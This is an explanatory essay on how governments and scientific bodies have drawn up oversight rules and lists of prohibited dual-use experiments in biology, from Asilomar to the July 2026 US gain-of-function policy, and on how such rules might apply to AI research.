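# Oversight norms and lists of prohibited experiments for dual-use AI research

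## What do dual-use oversight and a prohibited experiment mean?

Dual-use research is research with a legitimate purpose whose results or products someone could also use to cause serious harm. The usual examples come from biology. A virologist may try to make a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals to learn whether it could start a human pandemic. If the attempt works, it answers the question but also creates a new virus that might cause a pandemic. Oversight norms are the rules and customs that governments, funding agencies and scientific bodies use to decide who must review such an experiment, what precautions it needs, and whether anyone should do it at all. A prohibited experiment is one that the rules forbid or bar from funding, whatever safeguards the researcher offers.

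Biology has had norms of this sort for decades. In artificial intelligence they are newer and much less settled, and people who want to build them tend to borrow biologists' vocabulary. That vocabulary needs some care because its central term, "dual-use", has two meanings.

### Two senses of "dual use"

In arms control, "dual use" refers to technology intended for civilian purposes that can also be used by the military, according to the National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), the US advisory study widely known as the Fink report. The Conversation's *Defining dual use research* gives the example of thiodiglycol, a common solvent found in some cosmetics that is also an ingredient of mustard gas. Governments respond to this kind of dual use mainly by controlling who may buy the material. Some forty countries coordinate their export controls on such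 chemicals through the Australia Group.

The second contrast is between beneficial and harmful use. Techniques that help biologists understand disease could also help a hostile government or terrorist group make a new biological weapon. The National Research Council was concerned with this dilemma.

The contrast between military and civilian use often doesn't match the contrast between harmful and beneficial use. A drug that treats post-traumatic stress in soldiers has a military use that is also beneficial. The cult Aum Shinrikyo was a civilian organisation, but it released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Issues in Science and Technology's *Limits of Dual Use* describes the older sense as strategic and the newer one as moral, and debates about which experiments to allow mostly concern the moral sense. A third contrast, between offence and defence, comes up less often.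 From 1997 to 2000, American researchers in Project Clear Vision rebuilt Soviet bomblets designed to spread biological agents. The United States maintained that the aim was protection, but such work is close to what the treaty against biological weapons forbids.

Taken literally, the moral sense of "dual-use" covers nearly everything. Selgelid (2016), in *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis commissioned by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), concedes that almost any research could serve some malevolent purpose. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of kitchen knives, which households need every day. Kitchen knives also figure in at least half of knife crimes, yet it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. A rule that applied whenever misuse was possible would require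 committee review of every kitchen knife and most of organic chemistry.

Several writers have therefore looked for a narrower test. Grinbaum and Adomaitis suggest a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence, which a single knife does not have. Miller (2018), in *Concept of Dual Use*, also accepts large-scale harm as sufficient and does not require a weapon or a military purpose, since some research that alters pathogens involves neither. Forge (2010), in *A note on the definition of "dual use"*, would instead consider whether anyone has the capacity and the will to misuse the research. On that approach, the same finding could be dual-use in one decade and harmless in another, which is realistic but makes it difficult to write a rule.

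From 2012 to 2026, US policy used the term dual-use research of concern (DURC) for the small part of dual-use life-sciences research that officials judged could be directly misused with grave consequences. The words "of concern" narrow the category, which is necessary because even a kitchen knife is dual-use, but they don't specify how likely or how large the harm must be.

### Where the harm comes from

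An experiment can do harm through an accident during the work, misuse of what it produces, or misuse of the knowledge it yields.

Biologists call protection against accidents biosafety. In 2014, for example, an incomplete procedure at a laboratory of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention left anthrax spores alive, and workers came into contact with them. Biosecurity is protection against theft and deliberate release, for example if a thief or a disgruntled employee takes an organism out of the freezer and releases it.

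People can misuse knowledge without access to the laboratory that produced it. In 2002 one team published its synthesis of a live polio virus from chemical components, and in 2005 another published its reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Both teams had legitimate aims, but critics objected, as Selgelid recounts, that papers with full methods amounted to recipes for would-be bioterrorists. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information becomes known.

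Official risk assessment has followed much the same division. In 2014 the US government paused funding for certain experiments that could make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous, and the NIH hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's 2016 assessment, summarised in Pandora Report's *The Gryphon Scientific Biosecurity Collection*, had separate parts on accidents, intentional acts against the laboratory, misuse of information, and benefits.

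The separation matters in practice because a safeguard against one source of harm may do nothing about another. For example, two studies published in 2012 made the H5N1 bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets, the best animal model for human influenza. Some critics wanted such work confined to laboratories at biosafety level 4, the highest level of containment. One team had worked at an enhanced level 3 and vaccinated its staff, which its defenders considered equivalent. Neither arrangement could stop a reader of the published paper from misusing the methods. To address that risk, the US advisory board on biosecurity first recommended leaving out the detailed methods, but later approved publishing revised versions in full.

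One source of harm can also increase another. For example, publishing a method may lead other groups to repeat the work in laboratories with weaker oversight, where an accident is more likely. Selgelid adds that accident risk is perhaps easier to measure than the risk of malevolent use, which depends on people nobody can survey.

Writers disagree about whether "dual use" should cover accidents, which are not strictly misuse. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* describes a University of Maryland proposal that included inadvertent harm, which it says is broader than the definition in the Fink report. Oversight bodies can rely less on this distinction, because whoever decides whether an experiment should go ahead has to consider both accidents and misuse.

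### How strong a rule can be

The strongest kind of rule is a ban, which applies no matter who funds the work. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but permits research for peaceful or protective purposes. The same laboratory procedure could therefore be lawful or a breach of the treaty depending on its purpose, which an inspector might not be able to determine by watching.

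Refusing to fund research is weaker than prohibiting it, though officials sometimes describe both in the same words. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) ended federal support for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it defines as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of one of seven listed outcomes and could cause significant negative societal consequences. Eight days later the director of the NIH called this an "explicit prohibition" in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It is one for anyone who depends on federal grants, but a footnote to the policy acknowledges that stopping all such work by all US entities would take further legislation. The policy only strongly encourages institutions without federal money to adopt equivalent oversight.

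When a rule requires permission after review, an experiment is prohibited by default but can be approved if the case for it is good enough. For example, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restricted experiments* section bars anyone in the United States from carrying out certain transfers of drug resistance into especially dangerous pathogens unless the Secretary of Health and Human Services approves the experiment, and then only on the conditions the Secretary sets.

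Required precautions are the mildest of the four. The experiment may go ahead if the laboratory meets a standard, such as a containment level. Opponents of a level 4 requirement for the ferret work still argued that it would add expense, slow research and shut out scientists in poorer countries.

An experiment is prohibited, in the sense used above, only if it is banned or refused funding. For most of their history, the American rules did not prohibit experiments in this sense. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes the DURC policies as a way to oversee research that could be used for dangerous purposes, without prohibiting the research or its publication. According to the National Research Council, the Fink committee had also chosen, on principle, to build channels between scientists and government rather than look for areas of research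 to prohibit, and it doubted that anyone could draw a categorical line in advance between legitimate and forbidden research.

The US Government now takes the opposite view, at least for the worst cases. It holds that the benefits of some research clearly do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should undertake it under any circumstances. This is the main disagreement behind any list of prohibited experiments. A ban set in advance spares reviewers from arguing each case with an applicant who badly wants approval. But it also rules out the exceptional experiment that would have been worth the risk, and it works only if its drafters can describe the dangerous cases without also banning many harmless ones.

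### What brings a rule into play

An agent list defines when a rule applies by naming the materials it covers. The simplest example is smallpox. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, a committee convened in 1999 oversees all research with the live virus, whatever the experiment. The United States keeps a longer list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat to public, animal or plant health. An agent list is easy to apply because a laboratory can check it against the contents of its freezers. Its weakness is that the danger also depends on the experiment, so a harmless test on a listed agent must go through the full procedure, while an alarming modification of an unlisted one may not be reviewed at all.

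An outcome list identifies experiments by their possible results. The National Research Council proposed seven types of "experiments of concern", including making an infectious agent more lethal and making vaccines ineffective, and wanted any such study to need approval from a local biosafety committee before it began. This kind of list can cover work on a pathogen that nobody thought to name. But scientists run experiments because they do not know the results, so applying the list depends on someone's prediction.

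Case-by-case risk assessment does not use a list, at least for the final decision. In January 2017, the Obama administration issued guidance for experiments on potential pandemic pathogens. Its criteria included whether the experiment was the only way to answer the scientific question and whether its benefits exceeded its risks. Selgelid proposes eight considerations, including how important the question is, how manageable the risks are, and whether the risks fall on people who will not benefit. A study can do better or worse on each, rather than simply passing or failing, and ends up somewhere on a spectrum from praiseworthy to unacceptable. This approach covers more of what matters than a list can, but it is much harder for reviewers to apply, and two sensible committees may reach different answers.

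Real policies mix these methods. The DURC rules applied only to listed types of experiment involving listed agents. The US Government describes its 2026 policy as a move from a "list-based" to a "risk-based" approach, but the policy's central definition is still a list of outcomes.

### What an experiment is in AI

A modern AI model learns most of its behaviour from data rather than from rules programmed by engineers. It does this in a training run, a computation that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal parameters, called weights, so that its outputs fit the data better. Training a frontier model, a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability yet reached, takes a very large number of specialised chips. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. Fine-tuning costs far less than the original run and can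 add a skill or remove a safeguard. During or after fine-tuning, testers evaluate the model by giving it questions and tasks. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks whether the model can do something harmful, such as attack a computer network. Finally, the developer may release the model, either by letting people use it through the company's own computers or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

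"Experiment" can therefore mean a training run, a round of fine-tuning or an evaluation, and a rule has to specify which. Release is closer to publication in biology, but the parallel is loose. Someone who reads a paper about a virus still needs a laboratory and considerable skill to produce the virus, while anyone who copies a file of trained weights has the product itself. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) places ideas, pseudocode, detailed papers, training data, trained models, source code and finished products on a single scale of availability. The more a researcher shares, the less expertise an outsider needs to misuse the work. The distinction between misusing a product and misusing knowledge is fairly clear for pathogens but much less clear for AI.

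The 2026 policy on biological research does not prohibit purely computational work, including the development of models that could help design new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person on a government list of concern is involved. Grinbaum and Adomaitis see nothing in the idea of dual-use research of concern that confines it to biology, and propose extending it to the large language models behind today's chatbots. They also point out that one such model produces outputs for many purposes, so its risks are harder to predict than those of a system built for a single task. This makes an outcome list harder to write for these models than for influenza, whose effects are well known.

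The question is whether anyone can write rules of this kind for AI research that are precise enough to stop a hazardous experiment and narrow enough to leave ordinary work alone, and who would write and enforce them. Review boards, AI companies, governments and technical standards bodies could each take on the job. They would have to deal with frontier models and also with safety-critical learned systems, whose failure could injure or kill and whose behaviour comes partly from data.

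## How did biology draw up its lists of hazardous experiments, and how well did they work?

Biologists drew up their first list of hazardous experiments in the 1970s, soon after they learned to cut DNA from two different organisms and join the pieces into what they called recombinant DNA. A researcher could put a gene from a toad into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and the bacterium would copy the gene every time it divided. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could cause disease if it escaped from the laboratory.

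The scientists doing this work raised the concern themselves. In July 1973 participants at a research conference voted to send an open letter to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee. A year later the committee's members asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, and called for an international meeting. The meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar Conference Center in California. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976), 150 people attended, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 members of the press and four attorneys.

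### Asilomar and the bans of 1976

The Asilomar participants agreed that most recombinant DNA research should go ahead, provided containment matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, showered before leaving, and filtered or incinerated the exhaust air from their safety cabinets. The participants also wanted biological barriers, such as strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Researchers had to test these strains rigorously before relying on them.

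The statement then matched types of experiment to levels. Work with bacteria that already exchange genes in nature could usually proceed at the lowest level. DNA from warm-blooded animals needed "moderate risk" facilities, because it might contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The statement listed three kinds of experiment as too dangerous for any facility then available: copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of a recombinant culture that could make harmful products.

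Berg and colleagues called their risk ratings interim, expected to revise them up or down, and acknowledged that no classification of experiments could "anticipate all situations". The deferrals depended on what containment could achieve in 1975, so better containment could in principle end them.

In June 1976 NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with its own Guidelines, which NIH (1976) described as stricter. The Guidelines named six classes of experiment that researchers were not to perform for the time being:

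- copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or from certain cancer-causing viruses;
- making recombinant DNA with genes for potent toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- using plant pathogens to make recombinants likely to be more virulent or to infect more species;
- deliberately releasing any organism that contained recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving a microbe a drug resistance that it was not known to acquire naturally, if this could make a disease harder to treat;
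- growing more than 10 litres of a recombinant culture known to make harmful products, unless NIH's advisory committee approved the work for its direct benefit to society.

NIH had also considered refusing to fund any recombinant DNA research, judging each project individually without guidelines, and leaving the matter to general federal regulation. It conceded in its impact statement that the hazards were still speculative. Confidence in the Guidelines rested mainly on scientists' judgement, because there was so little experience to go on.

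The bans also had limited reach because the original Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). NIH expected other laboratories to adopt them voluntarily, and its director planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures. NIH later applied the Guidelines to all such research at any institution that received NIH money for it, including projects NIH did not fund. Each institution had to maintain an Institutional Biosafety Committee to review the work locally.

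NIH gradually replaced the bans with requirements for permission. From 1978 its director could grant exceptions, and under the 1994 *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a laboratory could copy genes for very potent toxins if both NIH and its local committee agreed. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (1983), an account by an NIH official, still described the risks as hypothetical. Years of work without a known disaster made the original bans look excessive, but we can't tell from this record how much was due to the hazard being small all along and how much to containment.

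### From accidents to misuse

The 1976 Guidelines mainly protected against accidental infection. Deliberate misuse received more attention from the 1990s. The US Government created the Select Agent Program in 1996 after a researcher with ties to white supremacist groups tried to obtain plague bacteria from a culture collection. The program at first controlled transfers of 42 pathogens and toxins. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, Congress barred certain people from possessing select agents and added registration and background checks. The National Academies point out that these laws covered how pathogens were handled and set no requirements for publishing results.

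An agent list could not cover everything that worried biologists. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make pest mice infertile reported that a mousepox virus they had altered unexpectedly killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people and was not a select agent, but the result suggested that someone might be able to defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way.

The Fink report of 2004 therefore listed experiments by what they might achieve. Its seven "experiments of concern" were those that would:

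- show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
- confer resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent;
- make a pathogen easier to transmit;
- change the range of species that a pathogen can infect;
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection;
- enable someone to turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon.

None of these entries names an organism, so the list would have covered the mousepox result. But reviewers might still have missed it before the experiment, since the researchers themselves did not expect it.

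The government acted first on the report's call for an advisory body, establishing the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity in 2005. The board spent several years developing recommendations on dual-use research. There was no government-wide policy based on a list of effects until 2012.

### One of 15 agents and one of seven effects

When that policy came, in March 2012, officials were in the middle of the dispute over the two H5N1 studies in ferrets. The policy combined the Fink report's approach with a short agent list. Research came within its scope only if it met both of these conditions:

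1. It used one of 15 listed agents and toxins. These included highly pathogenic bird flu, the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus, smallpox, Ebola virus, the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax, and botulinum toxin.
2. It produced, aimed to produce or could reasonably be expected to produce one of seven listed effects.

The seven effects followed the Fink report fairly closely. Officials merged drug resistance with evasion of detection and left out the category on weapons. They added two new effects: making a host population more susceptible and recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

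A project that met both conditions counted as DURC only if officials could also reasonably anticipate a significant threat from misuse, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture or national security, for example. ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a summary from the US health department's preparedness agency, describes this test.

The ferret studies began before this policy existed, but they illustrate how it works. The mousepox study is a useful comparison.

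| Question | H5N1 ferret studies | Mousepox study |
|---|---|---|
| Does it use one of the 15 agents? | Yes, highly pathogenic bird flu | No |
| Does it involve one of the seven effects? | Yes, greater transmissibility and a wider host range | Yes, a less effective vaccine |
| Could someone directly misuse it with grave consequences? | Reviewers must judge, and probably yes | The question does not arise |
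| What follows? | A plan to reduce the risk | No review under the policy |

The ferret studies pass the first two tests easily. The teams were looking for greater transmissibility, so reviewers would not have had to predict a surprising result. The third test needs more judgement, but the advisory board's first recommendation, to withhold the detailed methods, suggests that its members thought misuse was a real possibility.

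Even so, the policy would not have prohibited the studies. The funding agency and the researchers would have had to agree on a plan to reduce the risk, which might have meant changing the design, adding safety measures or deciding in advance how to communicate the results. The agency could refuse funding if it thought no plan was good enough.

The policy would then have had reviewers weigh the benefits, but it did not settle scientists' disagreement about them. In the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), supporters argue that knowing which mutations matter helps officials choose vaccine strains, and that only such an experiment can prove that a natural virus could acquire the ability to cause a human pandemic. Critics answer that safer approaches, such as developing vaccines that protect against many strains, could deliver the public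 health benefits. The stakes were high because estimates put the fatality rate among known human cases of H5N1 at about 60%.

Under a presidential directive of 1985, the government is to classify the results of federally funded basic research if it wants to control them. The advisory board could only recommend that journals leave something out. If a journal had removed the methods from a paper, sharing them with foreign scientists might have required an export licence, and the public could have used the Freedom of Information Act to request any unclassified copy the government held, unless an exemption applied. The National Academies record that a month after the government adopted the DURC policy, with its list of hazardous experiments, a new charter removed the board's power to review and give guidance on specific experiments.

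The 2012 policy had dealt with the agencies that fund research. In September 2014 the government added a policy for research institutions, which required them to identify work on the 15 agents, assess it for the seven effects and manage the risks. ASPR's explanation is that institutions know best what happens in their own laboratories. Institutions could also review other kinds of research, but that research would not come under federal oversight.

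### The funding pause and P3CO

The next measure, the funding pause of October 2014, followed a series of accidents in government laboratories. It covered experiments that could be expected to make influenza viruses or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Neither coronavirus was among the 15 agents, so the pause covered research that the DURC policies did not.

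The pause affected few projects, at least on paper. The Congressional Research Service reports that NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions, identifying projects and contracts it believed the pause covered. A funding agency could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, and NIH allowed several projects to resume, including work on animal models of MERS. Scientists need such models to test drugs and vaccines, but adapting a human virus to mice also makes it more harmful in a mammal. The wording of the pause therefore covered this more ordinary and useful research as well as the ferret studies.

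NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its framework for potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight, known as P3CO. Like the Fink report's list, the framework identified research by its result. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. A proposal needed special review if the experiment was expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or more virulent. Naturally occurring strains and pathogens that resulted from surveillance or vaccine development did not count as enhanced.

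The review took place before funding. NIH or another HHS agency first decided whether a proposal seemed to meet the definition. If it did, a department-level committee examined the risks and benefits, and the agency then decided whether to fund it. The agency therefore controlled which proposals the committee saw.

The committee saw only a handful of projects. HHS was the only federal department to set up such a process, and the only part of government to report funding this kind of research, according to the Congressional Research Service. Supporters of the existing rules took the small number of projects as evidence that oversight was adequate, but the number would also be small if agencies were failing to refer proposals they should have sent.

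Outsiders cannot estimate how many risky proposals the framework missed, or how many it improved, because HHS did not release the committee's assessments or say how many proposals, if any, researchers withdrew after referral. The website where it listed approved projects is no longer active. HHS defended the confidentiality by saying that reviewers need to be candid about individual proposals. That argument has some merit, and publishing a rejected proposal could also spread the methods that alarmed reviewers.

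### Two disputed cases

Arguments about individual projects are more informative than the totals. The best-known concerns a 2014 NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American research organisation. Under this grant, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology combined a bat coronavirus with spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses. Spike proteins help a virus bind to its host, and the researchers found that the modified virus could infect human cells.

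Some critics say that the 2014 pause should have covered the work and that HHS should later have reviewed it under P3CO. Others reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the experiment had not enhanced its transmissibility. NIH reportedly concluded that the project met neither set of criteria. The disagreement is partly about what "enhanced" means. Because the word implies a comparison, reviewers need to know what to compare the new virus with, which property matters, and how large a difference counts as enhancement.

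A study at Boston University raised the same difficulty in 2022. Researchers there gave an early strain of the virus that causes Covid-19 the spike protein of the Omicron variant. In one experiment, the combined virus killed most of the infected mice, while Omicron caused only mild illness and the early strain killed even more mice than the combined virus did. The combined virus was therefore much more dangerous than Omicron, as critics emphasised, but somewhat less dangerous than the early strain, as the university emphasised.

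The university and NIH also disagreed about who should have been told. The university said that its own biosafety committee and Boston's public health authority had approved the work, and that it had no duty to consult NIH because NIH money had not directly paid for the experiments. NIH officials said they had not known about the experiments beforehand and wanted to examine whether the work should have gone through federal review. The DURC policies did not require a review, whatever the effect of the experiment, because the virus was not one of the 15 agents they covered.

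Neither case led to a known escape. Whether a laboratory incident contributed to the Covid-19 pandemic is a separate, unresolved question. In December 2024 the majority on a US House subcommittee concluded that the virus probably emerged from a research-related accident, while the minority considered both a natural and a laboratory origin plausible. The pandemic therefore cannot safely be counted either as a failure of these rules or as irrelevant to them.

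The evidence is poor even for ordinary accidents. Institutions report some incidents to NIH and other agencies, depending on the pathogen and the funding source, and don't disclose the rest. No single repository collects all the incidents. Researchers therefore can't say confidently how often an enhanced virus might escape, or whether laboratories under the DURC policies had fewer accidents than others.

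### The wider net of 2024

In 2023 the biosecurity advisory board recommended substantially expanding both sets of rules. The DURC policies would cover any human, animal or plant pathogen instead of 15 agents. P3CO would apply even when researchers started with a pathogen that was not itself a pandemic threat, and it would no longer automatically exempt surveillance and vaccine development.

In May 2024 the White House accepted part of this advice and issued a single policy to replace the DURC policies and P3CO. The policy divided research into two categories. Like the 2012 policy, Category 1 required both a listed agent and a listed outcome, but its list of agents was much longer and included every select agent. Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*, a guide for its researchers, prints "AND" in capitals between the agents and the outcomes. A researcher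 whose project met both conditions had to notify the funding agency, which would decide whether the work belonged in the category.

Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. Like P3CO, it had no agent list, and it applied to an experiment that enhanced a pathogen whatever organism the researcher started with. It also lowered the severity threshold to include pathogens likely to cause moderate disease. Projects in this category needed review by the institution, the funding agency and, where there was one, the agency's parent department.

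The policy had little chance to be tested. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but on May 5 an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace it. The July 2026 policy then replaced it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) notes that the new policy moved away from listed agents towards a broader assessment of risk.

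### How much of the trouble came from the lists?

Lists have advantages besides being easy to check. Most projects never need a meeting, which saves money for institutions that complain, with some justification, about overlapping rules. The answer also depends less on who is on the committee, which matters because, as the Congressional Research Service observes, institutions vary widely in their expertise, resources and attitudes to biosecurity. Under a list, two laboratories planning the same work on the same virus should at least enter the same procedure.

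A narrow list also protects research that nobody is worried about. "Gain of function" literally covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and biologists make such changes constantly. A ban on everything the phrase covers could disrupt work on health, biofuels and pollution cleanup.

The obvious weakness of a list is that it has gaps. The DURC policies covered the same 15 agents from 2012 until 2024, even though a new coronavirus caused a pandemic during that time. The law requires officials to review a separate list, of select agents, at least every two years. More frequent revision would have helped the DURC policies, but Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, argues that no number of lists can cover everything that biologists might do. He is a critic of risky virology who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now,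 but the Asilomar participants had said much the same on this point.

Self-reporting is another weakness. The investigator is usually the first to judge whether a project is within scope, and understands the experiment best but also has the most to lose from a delay. A list of effects leaves more room for wishful thinking than a list of agents. Someone can also describe a project in a way that keeps it just outside the definition.

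Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. A company that took no federal money could ignore the DURC policies, P3CO and the 2024 policy. The Select Agent Program does apply to private laboratories and carries civil penalties, but it covers only those who handle agents on its list. In 2023 it had 226 registered organisations and 8,599 registered individuals. Stricter conditions on grants might push some research into companies or overseas, where American officials would know less about it.

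Some of these criticisms would apply equally to oversight without lists. The 15-agent list was itself too short, and the mousepox study and the coronavirus disputes show that agents and effects are each hard to specify. But self-reporting and the lack of authority over private work would cause just as much trouble for a committee that judged every experiment on its merits, if it also relied on researchers to come forward and could only withhold grants. There was little power to enforce the lists, and replacing them with case-by-case judgement would not by itself create more.

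### NIH's draft replacement for its Guidelines

The NIH Guidelines, first issued in 1976, are still in force after many revisions. In slides from June, NIH (2026) described them as "technique-based", because they apply to research that uses recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. They therefore cover some harmless genetic engineering but not unmodified pathogens, however dangerous.

On 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to cover all biomedical laboratory research that involves a known or potential risk to human health and uses natural pathogens, genetically modified organisms other than plants, toxins or certain infectious proteins. How much review a project needs would depend on its risk:

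- NIH and the local biosafety committee would both have to approve the riskiest or most uncertain work. This includes research on new or emerging agents for which there is no established risk classification or recommended containment level.
- The full local committee would approve research on other dangerous pathogens and much of the work on genetically modified organisms.
- One or more members could approve simpler projects on the committee's behalf, such as those with well-understood cell lines. A comparison table from NIH (2026) notes that the current Guidelines do not permit this.

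The draft still uses lists, but it addresses one of their familiar faults. Scientists sort pathogens into four risk groups, and the draft warns that an agent missing from the lists for the three higher groups does not automatically belong in the lowest. Researchers would have to assess an unlisted agent from what they know about it and its relatives. If a new organism combines sequences from several sources, they would also have to consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts.

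NIH also wants better information about accidents. Institutions would have to notify it of serious incidents within 24 hours or as soon as they learned of them, and post reports on a public website. A new national centre would collect voluntary, confidential reports of near misses. NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless the incident led to an infection or a release into the environment. If laboratories cooperated, researchers might eventually have the accident data they now lack.

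The policy would cover all relevant research at any institution that receives NIH funding, including projects paid for by others. It would not bind a company that takes no NIH money, although NIH has asked how to encourage such organisations to comply voluntarily. The separate policy of July 2026 still governs whether the government should fund dangerous gain-of-function research at all.

The draft is not yet in force. NIH is accepting comments until 19 October 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after it publishes a final version. Until then, laboratories must continue to follow the existing Guidelines, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page.

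## How does the US policy of July 2026 decide which experiments are prohibited?

The policy of July 2026 resulted from Executive Order 14292 of 5 May 2025. The order gave the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science office, 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy (Congressional Research Service, 2025). OSTP's replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline. In the meantime, it was unclear whether the older rules still applied.

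The order also suspended federal funding for work that might be dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. NIH stopped accepting applications for this research with due dates after 7 May 2025. In June, NIH (2025) gave the institutions it funds until the end of the month to look for any projects meeting the order's definition that NIH had not already identified.

### The two-part test

The 2026 policy bars federal money for an experiment that meets both parts of a test. The first part concerns what the experiment does to a biological agent. It covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

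1. making the agent's effects more harmful;
2. disrupting a useful immune response, or making immunisation against the agent less effective;
3. making the agent resistant to treatments or preventive measures that doctors or farmers use against it, or harder to detect;
4. making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues the agent can infect;
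6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent;
7. creating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent.

According to a footnote, the first outcome includes creating mirror organisms. These are hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural cells, and some scientists fear that immune systems would not recognise them.

The second part of the test is whether the research could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or another critical system. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. Reviewers may add up harms across sectors, so several moderate losses could together be significant. They may also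 count an information hazard, so a dangerous finding could meet this part of the test even if the organism never left the laboratory.

Without the second part of the test, much routine research would be ineligible for federal funding, because the policy defines "biological agent" so broadly. The term covers any microbe, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living organism, spoil food or equipment, or damage natural resources. It also covers components of microbes, including synthetic ones. Biologists often change the host range or stability of these agents for ordinary reasons, for example to study a human disease in mice.

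The policy is unclear about whether a project's benefits can exempt it from the ban. Its opening section rejects the most dangerous research "in any circumstance", which suggests that no benefit could justify it. But a footnote to the definition calls for weighing a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against the possible harm to society. An applicant could therefore argue that a useful vaccine study falls outside the definition, and reviewers would still have to weigh benefits against harms before deciding whether the ban applied.

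### How likely the outcome must be

The same seven outcomes and possible consequences define a second category, "potential DGOF research", which the government may still fund after an independent review. The two categories differ mainly in how likely the outcomes are.

| Category | Link to the seven outcomes | Could it cause significant negative societal consequences? | Federal funding |
|---|---|---|---|
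| DGOF research | Seeks or achieves one, or has a substantial risk of achieving one | Yes | Prohibited |
| Potential DGOF research | Could potentially result in one | Yes | Possible after independent review |

Under the policy, an experiment "has the potential" to produce an outcome if scientists with relevant expertise would generally expect that outcome to have a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will occur. An outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count.

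An experiment needs no special review if a listed outcome is highly unlikely, needs review if the likelihood is non-trivial, and loses all federal support if the risk is substantial. The policy gives no numerical threshold for any of these terms and does not define "substantial risk". If experts put the chance of a more transmissible virus at 10%, one committee could reasonably call that substantial, which would end the project's federal support, while another could call it merely non-trivial and send the project for review.

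The policy can prohibit research because of its purpose, such as making a dangerous virus more transmissible, even if the attempt will probably fail. The word "achieves" also covers unexpected results, but only after they occur.

### An example from application to audit

Suppose a virologist wants federal money to find out why a vaccine for pigs protects poorly against newer strains of a respiratory virus. The virus occasionally infects farm workers but doesn't spread among people. She plans to compare strains that vets have already collected and to study altered versions of the virus to learn which changes matter. An altered version might evade the vaccine, which is the second listed outcome. If it escaped onto farms, pork producers could lose their export markets.

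Before applying, the virologist must decide whether the project is DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither, and attest to her answer in writing. She has to consider what others could do with her results as well as the risk from the virus itself. She thinks there is a real chance that a vaccine-resistant strain will appear, although she is not trying to make one, so she declares the project to be potential DGOF research.

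The university must have an institutional review entity, a committee of at least five people with enough expertise to assess the work and no conflicts of interest. The policy encourages universities to include local residents on the committee but does not require it. The virologist and the committee complete an initial risk-benefit analysis before she submits the proposal. A designated university official certifies, under penalty of law, that the application is accurate and truthful.

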